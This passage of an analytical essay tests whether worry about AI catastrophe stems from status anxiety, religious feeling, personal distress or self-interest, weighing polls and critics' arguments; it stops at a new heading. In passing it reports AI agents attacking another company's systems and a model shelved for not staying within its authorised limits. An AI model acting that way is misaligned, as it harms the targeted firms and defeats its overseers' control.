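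Crawford's explanation differs slightly from Cave's. She says affluent men worry about a future predator because so little else threatens them, which could be true of someone who had never taken pride in his intellect. In a post that pennmkse shared on Twitter, she also described the article as being about why billionaires fear such a predator. A billionaire's rank rests on what he owns, which could include a machine far cleverer than he is.

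### What Cave would have to add

Cave doesn't claim to have refuted anybody. He says the history makes the fear "easier to understand", and he calls the history's continuing influence on people's beliefs an assumption. He also grants that a separate fear, that AI will replace lawyers and other professionals, could be partly legitimate. But others make the argument more bluntly (one podcast guest, for instance, has blamed male status anxiety), and Cave's history can make their versions sound better supported than they are.

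A debunking critic would have to start from a belief, such as Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent, rather than a feeling. The critic would need evidence that particular people came to that belief because their status was threatened, and that the threat would have led them to it even if AI were harmless. The critic would also have to show that they have no other adequate grounds for it.

Status anxiety is only partly an off-track cause of concern about AI. A machine threatens a professor's rank only if it really can outdo her, and the case for AI catastrophe relies on machines becoming that capable. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, the threat to her rank would disappear along with much of the danger. But a superintelligent machine that did exactly what people asked would threaten her rank just as much as one that was about to escape their control. So her anxiety may respond to how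 capable machines are, but it can't respond to whether anyone can control them. A critic who found that anxiety lay behind her views would have good reason to discount her opinion about control, but less reason to discount her opinion about capability.

Cave's history also contains some evidence for people who worry about AI. He points out that the colonial powers used superior technology to conquer other peoples and as part of their justification for doing so. Although their claims about intelligence were false, they did have better weapons and ships, and the peoples they met suffered terribly as a result. Someone who worries about meeting anything much more capable than we are may be drawing a lesson from these cases. The lesson may not carry over to machines, but we don't need vanity to explain why a person would draw it.

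### What status anxiety predicts

If a threat to intellectual rank produces the belief in AI catastrophe, the belief should be more common where the threat is greater. Cave's argument about the elite then makes some fairly definite predictions:

- White men should expect catastrophe more than women and non-white people who know the same arguments, and so should people with more education or money.
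- Among people with equal education, those who value themselves mainly for being clever should worry more than those who value themselves for something else, such as kindness or courage. Their worry should grow when machines become good at the very thing they are known for.
- In an experiment, lowering someone's intellectual standing should raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

The comparison has to be between people who know the same arguments. If graduates worried more than non-graduates, that might only be because more of them had read about arguments such as instrumental convergence.

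Cave's argument about Western culture doesn't predict any of these differences, since women and the poor grew up with the same stories and ideas about intelligence. It does predict that Westerners will worry more than people from cultures that never tied intelligence to the right to rule. A critic should say in advance which of the two arguments they are using. Otherwise they can wait to see whether the worry is limited to clever men or shared by everyone, and then choose the argument that fits.

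### Why the loudest voices are a poor sample

Crawford's remark may well have been accurate, but it is about who speaks and gets listened to. Affluent white men are overrepresented among executives, professors and newspaper columnists, so they will be prominent on both sides of most public debates. Pinker and LeCun, two of the best-known sceptics, also fit her description.

Suppose that 1,000 people in a hypothetical country have a large public audience, and 700 of them are affluent white men. If 20 per cent of those men and 35 per cent of the other 300 people believe in AI catastrophe, the public will hear from 140 affluent white men who believe in it and 105 other believers. The men make up 57 per cent of the believers with a large audience, even though they are much less likely than the others to believe. To learn about the cause of the belief, we would have to compare how common it is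 in each group.

Critics also disagree about who is loudest. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* says the loudest prophets are the people building the systems they warn against. This may also be accurate, but as evidence it has the same weakness, because journalists have an obvious reason to quote people who build AI.

Most voters who think AI is likely to end humanity do not name it as a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from the end of May and the beginning of June. Of all voters polled, 27 per cent said that human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely and left AI off their list, and they made up over nine in ten of those who thought it was likely.

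By the autumn, 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned, and another 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Being concerned that something could happen is weaker than expecting it, and the poll followed weeks of alarming news. But white men of every income are roughly three in ten American adults, so even if all of them were concerned, most of the concerned would be other people. An explanation that applies only to affluent white men can't account for a worry this widespread.

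A defender of the status argument could reply that the public picked up the worry from the elite. That is possible, and it would make the elite's reasons matter more. It would also mean that most people who now worry do so because of what others told them, rather than because of any threat to their own rank.

### AI researchers

The argument ought to apply well to AI researchers, because others value them for their intelligence and they watch machines improve at close range. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey of more than 4,000 of them in over 90 countries, run by a team at University College London. The team asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand.

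Existential risk came up in 3.4 per cent of the answers, less often than malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the impact on jobs (7.1). Three other categories are close to the worry about losing control: alignment and control (4.0 per cent), the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0) and human disempowerment (1.0). Together with existential risk, they account for at most 10.4 per cent of the answers, and possibly fewer, because an answer could apparently fall into several categories.

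Karanam concludes that researchers are not, on the whole, concerned about existential risk, but the answers can't show that, because the team asked for each person's greatest worry. A researcher who gave extinction a one-in-ten chance might still answer "misuse" because she sees misuse every week. The team also asked only researchers, so we don't know whether people who depend less on their intellects would have mentioned extinction more or less often.

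The result still counts slightly against the status argument. If researchers dreaded machines catching up with them, we would expect more of them to name existential risk when asked what worries them most. Karanam also found that the proportion naming it was about the same in universities as in industry. The status argument would lead us to expect some difference, because if intellect lost its prestige, engineers would at least have their salaries, while professors would have less to fall back on.

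### Gender, education and income

In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 people in the United States to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). *Study Report*, by Travis M., gives the results. The researchers defined superintelligence as an AI that drastically surpasses human abilities in all domains and gains the power to shape civilisation, potentially in harmful ways. This is close to what Cave's elite should fear most.

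Superintelligence ranked thirteenth of the 16 problems, below scams and deepfakes, for example. The researchers reported no notable link between concern about superintelligence and gender, education, income, class or knowledge of AI. They reported a link only with spirituality, which is more relevant to religious explanations of the worry. Across all 16 problems, women were slightly more concerned than men, but education, income and class again did not predict concern.

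With about 400 participants, the margin of error on a correlation is about ±0.1, and the researchers didn't list correlations of 0.15 or weaker, so they could have missed a small effect of education or income. But if status anxiety were the main reason people fear superintelligence, the effect shouldn't be small. They also found that people who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others, including several, such as scams, that don't threaten anyone's intellectual rank. Much of the concern about superintelligence may therefore be part of a general unease about AI.

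The gender difference is the most consistent finding in other surveys too. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, being a woman was the only characteristic that consistently went with a more negative view. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also found that women rated AI somewhat lower than men. If status anxiety among men explained the worry, we would expect the opposite. This isn't decisive, though, because women might be more cautious about risks of all kinds. A PNAS Nexus study of about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada supports this. Caltech reports that differences in orientation to risk and exposure to AI help explain why women are more sceptical. If women are more cautious in general, status anxiety might raise men's worry without lifting it above women's.

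We could look for this by checking whether the gap between women and men narrows when the question is about machines taking over. There is a hint that it does, but the narrower gap is probably not a sign of status anxiety. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) lists women's share of the people who named each of various AI risks. Women were 54.0 per cent of those who named job losses and 55.5 per cent of those who named terrorism, but only 50.5 per cent of the 1,400 people who named loss of human agency. They were also 50.4 per cent of those who named disinformation and 45.8 per cent of those who named bias, and neither of these risks has much to do with machines outranking men.

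Survey results on education and income are mixed. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* found that people with higher incomes had more general concern about AI, as the argument predicts, but that people with more education were more likely to support its development. In a 2026 Fox News poll, 54 per cent of voters with household incomes of $100,000 or more had a favourable opinion of AI, compared with 43 per cent of all voters. Both surveys measured general attitudes to AI, which can be favourable even among people who think it might kill us.

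The nearest figures on worry about extinction itself come from the polling company YouGov. In early 2026 it found that 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, as were 43 per cent of those who had ever worked in the technology industry, a difference too small to mean much. An earlier YouGov poll, of 1,110 adults in late 2024, fits the status argument better. According to MarketingProfs, 36 per cent of them were concerned about AI causing human extinction, compared with 49 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. We can't tell from the poll whether people who say this take more pride in what they know, or whether they do know more and have become concerned because of it.

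Politics has made more difference lately. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives had this worry in 2023. By September 2026, it was 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives. AI became much more capable in those three years, so the threat to anyone's intellectual status grew. Anyone who attributes the worry to status anxiety would have to explain why it rose only among liberals.

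### The white male effect

White men rate many hazards as less risky than other people do, a finding that researchers who study risk perception call the "white male effect". If the effect holds for AI, white men worry about it least, although Cave expects them to worry most.

The surveys support half of it, since women tend to view AI more negatively than men. But in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, identifying as white was unrelated to any of the attitudes the researchers measured. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, found that non-white participants, and Black participants in particular, trusted AI more than white participants did. Non-white participants were also more likely to compare AI to a god or a genie, so their trust doesn't seem to have come from thinking it was weak.

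AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) supports the same conclusion about race. In June 2026, AIPI, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters whether the government should focus more on helping companies develop AI quickly or on reviewing advanced models for serious risks, and whether they supported a formal safety review before release.

| Group | Number of people | Prefer a focus on safety review | Support a formal safety review |
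|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 474 | 66% | 69% |
| Women | 533 | 71% | 61% |
| White | 702 | 71% | 70% |
| Black | 185 | 63% | 50% |
| Hispanic | 55 | 65% | 61% |
| Asian or other | 65 | 55% | 50% |
| College degree | 320 | 75% | 68% |
| No college degree | 687 | 65% | 63% |

White voters and graduates were more likely than others to support safety review, as the status argument predicts, and the ten-point gap between graduates and non-graduates is unlikely to be due to chance. But the answers are about policy, and the risks AIPI listed were cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to infrastructure. Voters could want a review because of these risks without ever having thought about a machine smarter than they are. Trust in government may matter too, since 40 per cent of Black voters, compared with 20 per cent of white voters, preferred to let companies lead on safety standards. The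 result for gender depends on the question. Women were less likely than men to support a formal review, mainly because twice as large a share of women (20 per cent) were unsure.

Separate figures for race and gender can't show whether white men differ from everybody else. We would need figures for white men as a group on a question about catastrophe, and pollsters may already have them. In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in September 2026, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The Blaze says in *Poll* (2026) that it asked Politico about the respondents' demographics and had no answer by its deadline.

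### Lowering someone's status in an experiment

An experiment could separate the effect of status anxiety from the effect of learning about AI better than a survey can. Suppose researchers recruit mathematicians and lawyers. They show half of each group news that an AI outperforms people at mathematics and the other half equally impressive news about law, then ask everyone how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Everyone's estimate may change because everyone has learned something about AI. But if status anxiety contributes to the worry, each group's estimates should change more after news about its own field than after news about the other.

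Even then, another explanation would be possible, because mathematicians can also judge better how hard the mathematics was. A cleaner test would hurt participants' pride without telling them anything about AI. Researchers could tell half of the participants that they had done badly on an intelligence test, and explain the deception afterwards. If those participants then gave a higher probability of extinction than the others, the blow to their pride would have changed their estimate.

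The researchers would have to measure whether people expect a catastrophe separately from how else they react to AI. People who feel humiliated by a machine might dislike it, want the government to ban it or insist that it isn't creative, without thinking that it will kill everyone. So an experiment could show that clever machines threaten people's sense of what makes humans special without explaining why anyone expects a catastrophe. The researchers would also have to control for other influences. *Are the robots taking over?* (2024), a paper on why people see AI as a threat, proposes that their views depend on how close they are to the technology, how much they know about it, whether they have general or specific uses in mind, and how the media present it.

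Part of Clearer Thinking's study loosely resembles an experiment on status. The researchers randomly assigned 203 participants to read a longer description of each problem. For superintelligence, these participants had to imagine an AI that is better at mathematics than the greatest human mathematician and understands psychology better than the greatest human psychologist. Average concern was only 0.14 points higher in this group, which could easily be chance. But that average covers all 16 problems, and the superintelligence description also included a warning that such an AI might take over every resource on the planet. A better test, which the existing data might allow, would be whether the longer description of superintelligence raised concern about it more among graduates than among other people.

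### Fear for one's job

Cave discusses the threat to professional jobs separately, and status anxiety explains that fear much better than it explains the fear of extinction. If people think of intelligence as the mark of the professional elite, an "intelligent" machine seems to compete with them for a place in it. A lawyer replaced by a machine loses rank while people in other jobs keep theirs, whereas extinction would take everything from everyone, including rank.

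People do seem to worry separately about losing work to AI and about extinction. In YouGov's poll of late 2024, 72 per cent were not concerned that advances in AI would make them lose their jobs or some of their hours, though over a third were concerned about extinction. Later YouGov polling found that concern about extinction had risen since March 2025, while the share of people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry had fallen. Surveys about AI at work, such as the study in PNAS Nexus, are therefore poor evidence about belief in catastrophe. Northeastern University (2026) reports that women in that study were more sceptical than men of AI in the workplace only when its economic effects were uncertain.

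### Gaining status from a warning

Some critics think that AI raises the status of the people who warn about it. The law professor Ryan Calo made this case in Undark after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement in 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Calo knew many of the people who signed and thought most of them were genuinely concerned. But he argued that persuading the public that AI could end humanity is an effective way for AI scientists to show that their work is important. (He suspected commercial motives as well.)

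Status anxiety explains public warnings better than it explains beliefs. Someone who tells a pollster that AI threatens human survival gains no prestige by it. Calo's claim also suggests that people close to AI will be keen to mention extinction. Few of the researchers in the London survey were, though they too had little prestige to gain from answering a survey.

In Cave's account, the elite worry about AI because it will lower their status, while in Calo's, scientists warn about it because it raises theirs. Both could be true, even of the same person. But a critic who picks the motive after learning what an AI researcher believes can find one for any belief. If the researcher is worried, the critic can say he fears losing status or wants more of it. If he isn't, the critic can say he is protecting his status by refusing to admit that a machine could match him, or enjoying the prestige of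 building something wonderful. Finding a status motive is therefore no evidence that it produced the belief.

The two explanations can be tested if they are taken separately. If fear of losing intellectual rank is the main cause, worry about catastrophe should be less common among people whose rank never depended on their intellect, but the surveys suggest it is about as common among them. If hope of prestige is the main cause, people who warn in public should give lower estimates of the risk in private. Coxon claims that the opposite happens at the AI companies, and an anonymous survey of their staff could test that claim.

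### How the status argument scores

| Condition | Fear of losing status | Hope of gaining status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A definite target | Partly met | Partly met |
| 2. A real cause | Not met | Not met |
| 3. An off-track cause | Partly met | Probably met |
| 4. No independent support | Not met | Not met |
| 5. A proportionate conclusion | Mostly met | Mostly met |

Cave's version of the argument targets a feeling and Calo's targets a public statement, so each needs a further step before it applies to anyone's belief. The elite Cave describes is also a different group from Crawford's billionaires.

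On the second condition, neither Cave nor Calo measures anybody's status anxiety or ambition. The surveys that come closest to a test mostly count against the idea that people worry about AI because they fear losing status, though some results on race, income and education are exceptions. The surveys offer little evidence on whether the hope of gaining status drives the worry.

If people worry about AI for reasons unrelated to the actual danger, prestige is a more plausible reason than fear of losing rank, because a frightening warning can bring attention whether or not the danger is real. Neither explanation addresses the arguments that concerned people give. For example, whether a machine with a badly specified goal would resist being switched off doesn't depend on how AI affects anyone's status.

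Cave claims only to make a fear easier to understand. Calo does say the risk is low, but his reason is about AI itself. He sees no obvious path from the models of 2023 to an AI that could get round every effort to contain it. He overreaches at the end of his article by accusing people of "pretending" that AI poses an existential threat, because he had already said he thought most of the signatories he knew were sincere.

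## Does the worry come from religion, personal distress or self-interest?

Calo's word "pretending" raises the question of whether people who warn about AI believe what they say. Critics who blame religious feeling or personal distress assume the warnings are sincere, and attribute the belief to needs that the believers may not recognise. Critics who blame self-interest are usually explaining public statements, and they need a further argument to explain why anyone holds the belief.

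### An apocalypse without God

In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci says early Christians hoped that God would intervene in history one last time, overthrow their oppressors, create a perfect world and resurrect the righteous in glorified bodies. He finds the same sort of promise among enthusiasts for intelligent machines, except that AI, evolution or the advance of technology takes the place of God.

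The anthropologist Beth Singler looked for this pattern in two communities, and found hope in one and despair in the other. The hopeful one was a small conference of transhumanists, who want to use technology to free people from suffering and death. They discussed redesigning people to be happier from birth, and they treated the Earth as disposable because they thought humanity's future was in space. When Singler remarked that their search for the ultimate basis of goodness sounded like talk about God, her discussion group strongly denied it.

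She found the despair on the forum LessWrong. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence devoted to ending suffering would have reason to punish everyone who had known it might exist and hadn't helped create it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, banned the topic and said the post had done some readers "actual psychological damage". Some members said they had heard the same story in Sunday school. Others recognised Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet because so much is at stake if he exists.

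"Roko's Basilisk" is among the ideas about AI that look most like religion, but the case for AI catastrophe doesn't depend on it. The Basilisk would punish people for failing to build it, whereas many people who worry about AI want developers to slow down or stop. Singler treats predictions of an AI apocalypse as comments on human nature and present-day society, and thinks people would miss these comments if they asked only whether the predictions came true. She doesn't conclude that the fears are groundless.

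The programmer Maciej Cegłowski goes further in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he published on Idle Words. He calls the belief in superintelligence a form of religion, and a clever one, because committed atheists can adopt it. In his account, believers imagine building something that knows everything and can do anything, and that will either look after us or have us at its mercy. They feel that they must act at once, and they need money. Cegłowski counts four routes to immortality in their beliefs, from medicine that keeps the body young to the chance that whoever runs our universe as a simulation is keeping backups.

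Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine that people in funny robes come to the door and announce that a UFO is on its way. You question them for an hour and can't fault their arguments, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Cegłowski calls this evidence about how they live and behave the outside view, and he thinks it should make you hesitate even if you have lost the argument. His talk also includes eleven arguments about AI risk itself, one of which is that Stephen Hawking's intelligence wouldn't have enabled him to get an unwilling cat into a carrier.

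Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (June 2026) recommended Cegłowski's talk and repeated its claim that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment". In the talk, Cegłowski qualified that claim with "given our current technology", and the technology has since changed. Ten years after he spoke, METR's investigators could study the written reasoning of AI agents that had attacked a real company.

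### Does the resemblance show a common cause?

Worry about AI could resemble religious belief in an apocalypse because the same need produces both, or because both are about the end of the world. Anyone warning of a real, approaching catastrophe would describe something very powerful, say that time was short and ask for money, as astronomers do when they want to track asteroids. Urgency and fundraising are therefore about as likely to accompany a true warning as a false one.

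Promises of eternal life are better evidence of a religious need, since a machine could be dangerous without making anyone immortal. But these promises are more a part of transhumanists' hopes than of the worry about AI. Early Christians expected God to rescue the righteous, while the feared AI catastrophe includes no rescue. Some people expect paradise if the builders get the machine right and extinction if they don't, and the religious explanation fits them best. It fits Wiener poorly, because he warned only of a machine that would carry out the wrong purpose.

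Cegłowski's examples show why the outside view can't replace checking the claim itself. He begins with the physicists of 1945, who had to ask whether an atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire by starting a self-sustaining reaction between nitrogen nuclei. The worry was apocalyptic, and they dealt with it by calculating that the margin of safety was satisfactory. They would have learned nothing about the danger by asking whether the person who raised it had a religious temperament.

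Later in the talk, he compares our present understanding of the mind with alchemy. Many alchemists had mystical ideas, and Cegłowski suggests that mercury poisoning gave them stranger ones. Yet they were right that one element can turn into another, and he says people eventually used this discovery to make a metal that can blow up a city with just two handfuls. A critic who dismissed the alchemists because of their mysticism would have wrongly rejected the idea that made this metal possible.

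The outside view is more useful to people who can't check the arguments themselves. Cegłowski recalls listening to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home through Vermont, and arriving convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Someone that easy to persuade learns little from finding an argument persuasive, so he is right to discount his reaction to Bostrom's book. But such a person would also have to discount his reaction to the sceptics, and the Idle Words talk doesn't help with that, because Cegłowski tells his listeners that he has caricatured Bostrom's argument in order to "vaccinate" them against it. One reader on LessWrong asked whether Cegłowski would have given the same talk if Bostrom had been in the audience with an hour to prepare a reply.

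To show that a religious need produces the worry, a critic would have to compare people who have the need with people who don't. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong members that Singler cites, 84.2 per cent of those who answered held no religious views, but only 29.9 per cent came from families without religion. Many members had evidently moved away from their parents' faith, and some may have been looking for a substitute. But plenty of educated people of their generation did the same without coming to worry about AI. Singler had no such comparison group, and she didn't set out to test a cause. Clearer Thinking did report a link between spirituality and concern about superintelligence in its survey of ordinary Americans. That is a reason to look further, although Cegłowski is describing convinced atheists.

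So the religious explanation fails the second condition, which requires a real cause. It does better on the third, because people would long for salvation whether or not any machine was dangerous.

### Valentine on distress

Valentine, who writes on LessWrong under that name, has been part of the community that worries about AI risk. In 2012 he co-founded CFAR, which ran workshops on clear thinking and had split off from Yudkowsky's AI research institute. He left in 2018. He says he realised two years later that he had been using the fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

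*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post, suggests how distress might feed the worry. Suppose that many very clever people suffered as infants, before they could think in words or knew that other people existed. An infant in pain cries so that somebody will hold it. An adult who still feels that pain can't cry to be held, so the whole world looks horrifying to him and he tries to make others see the horror too. When such people meet, they agree about how terrible things are. Each briefly feels heard, but nobody has comforted them, so they describe the danger in darker terms and the cycle repeats.

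Valentine hedges all this heavily. He isn't sure that anything of the kind is happening. He thinks there is sound logic behind the worry, and he had ordered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, before it came out. When a reader took him to be calling AI risk a non-issue and a case of projection, he replied that the extent to which he was saying so was "nonzero, but close to zero". (He added that he finds the idea more plausible than he thinks the forum does.)

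Valentine claims that people can use a real problem as a microphone, describing a true danger in whatever way gets the strongest response and losing sight of how big it is. This is a modest undercutting claim, and it meets the fifth condition, a proportionate conclusion, much more clearly than Cegłowski's argument does.

Valentine guesses that the danger is "probably not as dire as it always seems". But distress might equally make someone avoid a frightening subject and underrate the danger. Valentine also thinks that focusing on catastrophe may bring it closer, and writes that CFAR's main contribution was arguably to help inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI. If that focus does bring catastrophe closer, the community's troubled psychology is a reason to estimate the risk as higher.

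The trauma theory fails the second condition, since Valentine offers it as a guess and has measured nothing. A survey showing that concerned people are more distressed than others wouldn't confirm it, because expecting extinction could itself cause the distress. Researchers would have to measure distress before people encountered the arguments, or find out whether people lower their estimates of the risk when they recover.

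Valentine's own history is a very small version of that second test. He tried to give up the fear in 2020, and five years later he still thought there was a real concern. One man's account of himself is weak evidence, but it suggests that his belief had some support besides fear. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent, given with little visible dread, also fits the theory poorly.

Valentine also proposes a test. If the situation in January 2028 feels much as it did in 2025, he wants the community to pause and reconsider its focus on doom. A commenter replied that most of the people he knew who thought dangerous AI was coming soon expected it between 2032 and 2037, so nearly all of them already predicted an uneventful 2028. The arithmetic supports the commenter. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and thinks that, if it comes, there is a one in ten chance it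 will come before 2028. Reaching 2028 safely should lower her estimate only to about 23 per cent.

Valentine's proposal is stronger when it turns to *AI 2027*. If its forecasts fail, that might be because distress distorted them or because people read them and acted differently. He wants everyone to say beforehand how we could tell which explanation was right.

### Who gains from a warning?

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, sets out the argument from self-interest at length in his Noema essay of December 2025. He calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that an executive who says AI might destroy us presents himself as one of the few people responsible enough to build it. The executive can then justify racing ahead by saying that a less careful rival might get there first. Investors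 who believe they are paying for humanity's last invention will also ask fewer questions about profits.

O'Sullivan's main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, over a lack of candour. Employees recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave unless he returned. Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire them, and the board members gave way. O'Sullivan concludes that the motive was always profit, never saving humanity. The episode shows that money and loyalty can defeat a board, but the employees may have wanted to protect the value of their shares and also believed that AI was dangerous. Some may have thought that Altman was the safest person to run the company.

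His history of the idea also limits what his argument can explain. He traces it from Good and the mathematician John von Neumann, through Yudkowsky's circle, to Bostrom's book, and he grants that this abstract work clarified questions about control. All of it came before the boardroom strategy he describes, so commercial interest may explain why executives took up the idea but not why anyone thought of it in the first place.

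The best-known accusation of this kind came from David Sacks, President Trump's White House adviser on AI. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture means getting a regulator to serve a company's interests, for instance through rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

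According to 404 Media, Sacks was answering an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called AI "a real and mysterious creature". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the charge "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes a similar rebuttal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so a critic could question his motives in the same way.

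Sacks and O'Sullivan accuse the industry of nearly opposite things. O'Sullivan says talk of extinction helps AI companies escape regulation, while Sacks says it helps one of them bring regulation about. A company might want light rules for itself and heavy ones for its competitors, but a critic who claims this has to show that the rules work that way. President Biden's executive order on AI, which O'Sullivan mentions, didn't. It placed its firmest duties on the developers of very large models, which few startups can afford to train.

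Warning about AI risk has brought people influence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, note that the president of the European Commission repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction to the European Parliament in 2023. The same centre helped to draft the Californian bill on catastrophic risk that the governor later vetoed. Bareis and colleagues also say that alarmist claims bring their promoters attention, political power and venture capital. But they count the investor Marc Andreessen among those promoters, and he is one of the most prominent opponents of the worry. Their explanation covers Andreessen as well as Bostrom, so it doesn't specifically explain why people worry about AI.

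### From a motive to a belief

Someone can have a motive for saying something and different reasons for believing it. A surgeon earns more if his patient agrees to an operation, so the patient should be a little wary of his advice. But the surgeon may have recommended the operation because of what he saw on the scan. If a second surgeon, who has nothing to gain, reads the scan the same way, the first surgeon's fee no longer matters much.

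A motive can also influence a belief, and in 2019 the researcher Jessica Taylor described how this might happen without anyone consciously lying. She was writing about forecasts of how soon AI will match human abilities, known as timelines, and thought several pressures were making them too short.

One self-interested motive is money, because people who promise quick results raise more of it. Taylor's example is the Human Brain Project. In 2009 its founder predicted that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union gave it 1.3 billion euros. Many people already considered it a failure in 2013.

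Rivalry also gave researchers a reason to exaggerate. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers, and some American scientists later admitted in private that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to get more money from their own government. Taylor also argued that AI researchers punish doubters. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI research in 1965, he found that colleagues at MIT "dared not be seen having lunch" with him. Outsiders would then hear mostly from optimists, and honest people who relied on them would expect AI too soon.

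Taylor's argument is the most convincing of those from self-interest, because she explains how the interest would affect what people think and gives precedents. However, her argument is about timing, and she doesn't deny that AI could matter for human survival in the long run. Someone could accept all of it and still expect a catastrophe in 2080.

Readers also objected that she had looked at only one side. One compared her argument to explaining why people vote Democrat by listing their biases, without asking whether Republicans have any. This objection falls under the sixth condition, which requires applying one standard to both sides. Another reader pointed out that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits, and someone replied that nonprofits and academics have even stronger incentives than businesses. That may be true, but nobody in the exchange had measured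 those incentives.

The incentives Taylor described were probably real, but AI systems still went on to improve very quickly. Her argument gave people a reason to check the forecasts themselves, which they could do only by looking at the technology.

Self-interest often meets the first condition when it is used to explain why companies publicise the danger, because Sacks and Hall both name the company they have in mind. It clearly fails the fourth condition as an explanation of why people believe in the danger. People can accept the argument about instrumental convergence without earning anything from it, and a critic has to answer that argument no matter who benefits from it.

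### What people have given up

When warnings are good for business, an insincere employee is about as likely to give one as a sincere employee, so the warning alone is weak evidence of sincerity. Giving something up is better evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the people who warn about AI from inside the industry are sincere, and that 20 per cent of them would give up valuable shares because of their concern, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Someone who gives up the shares is then about 91 per cent likely to be sincere.

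NDTV reported in September 2026 that Coxon left Anthropic before his equity had vested, so he gave up shares in a company that was heading for a stock market listing. He may have gained an audience, and perhaps a new career. But Hall's suggestion of marketing before a listing fits him badly, because he gave up shares that the marketing was supposed to make more valuable.

Employees also issued a letter in July 2026 called "Pacing the Frontier". Signing it went against their self-interest only if it put their jobs or prospects at risk, and it is hard to say how much it did. In September, Amodei published an essay with almost the same title, and Altman said he agreed that the frontier needed pacing, so by then, at least, the phrase was unlikely to shock their employers.

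Companies have made sacrifices too. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. In September it paused the training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

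These decisions must have been expensive, but OpenAI had several reasons to make them. A company whose agents have broken into another firm's systems has to consider lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers. The pauses suggest OpenAI's managers took these failures of control seriously, but are weaker evidence of what they think about human extinction.

Warning people could also bring large gains. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to a source cited by Reuters. Its warnings evidently hadn't driven its customers away, though we can't tell from the figure whether they attracted any. Even a purely self-interested company of this size might pause for a few weeks in exchange for a reputation for caution. An individual who gives up his shares has no such business to protect, which makes Coxon's resignation better evidence of sincerity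 than OpenAI's pauses.

A person's sacrifices for a belief can show that he is sincere, but they aren't additional evidence that he is right. In the 1840s, followers of the American preacher William Miller expected the return of Christ, and some left their crops in the fields. They lost a great deal and were clearly sincere, but they were wrong.

A speaker's sincerity is at most a reason to stop dismissing the warning as marketing. It doesn't rule out Cegłowski's or Valentine's explanation, because a religious convert or a badly frightened person might also have given up the shares.

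## Do the same arguments undermine people who dismiss the risk?

Cave thinks that people who prize their intelligence have the most to lose from a cleverer machine. Turing (1950) thought the same people would be especially keen to believe that no such machine was possible. In his paper on whether machines can think, he replied to an objection he named "Heads in the Sand", which is that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't exist.

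Few people state this objection openly, but Turing believed it affects most of those who consider the question. We like to think that humans are superior to the rest of creation and in no danger of losing their "commanding position". He expected the feeling to be strong in intellectual people, because they value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base human superiority on it. He didn't think the objection needed refuting. He wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, and that people might look for it in the transmigration of souls.

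Critics have used pride in one's intellect to explain both fear of thinking machines and refusal to believe in them. But Turing was explaining disbelief in thinking machines, which is different from disbelief in AI catastrophe. His explanation doesn't apply to a sceptic who expects machines to outthink us but also expects us to keep control of them.

### Why people might dismiss the risk

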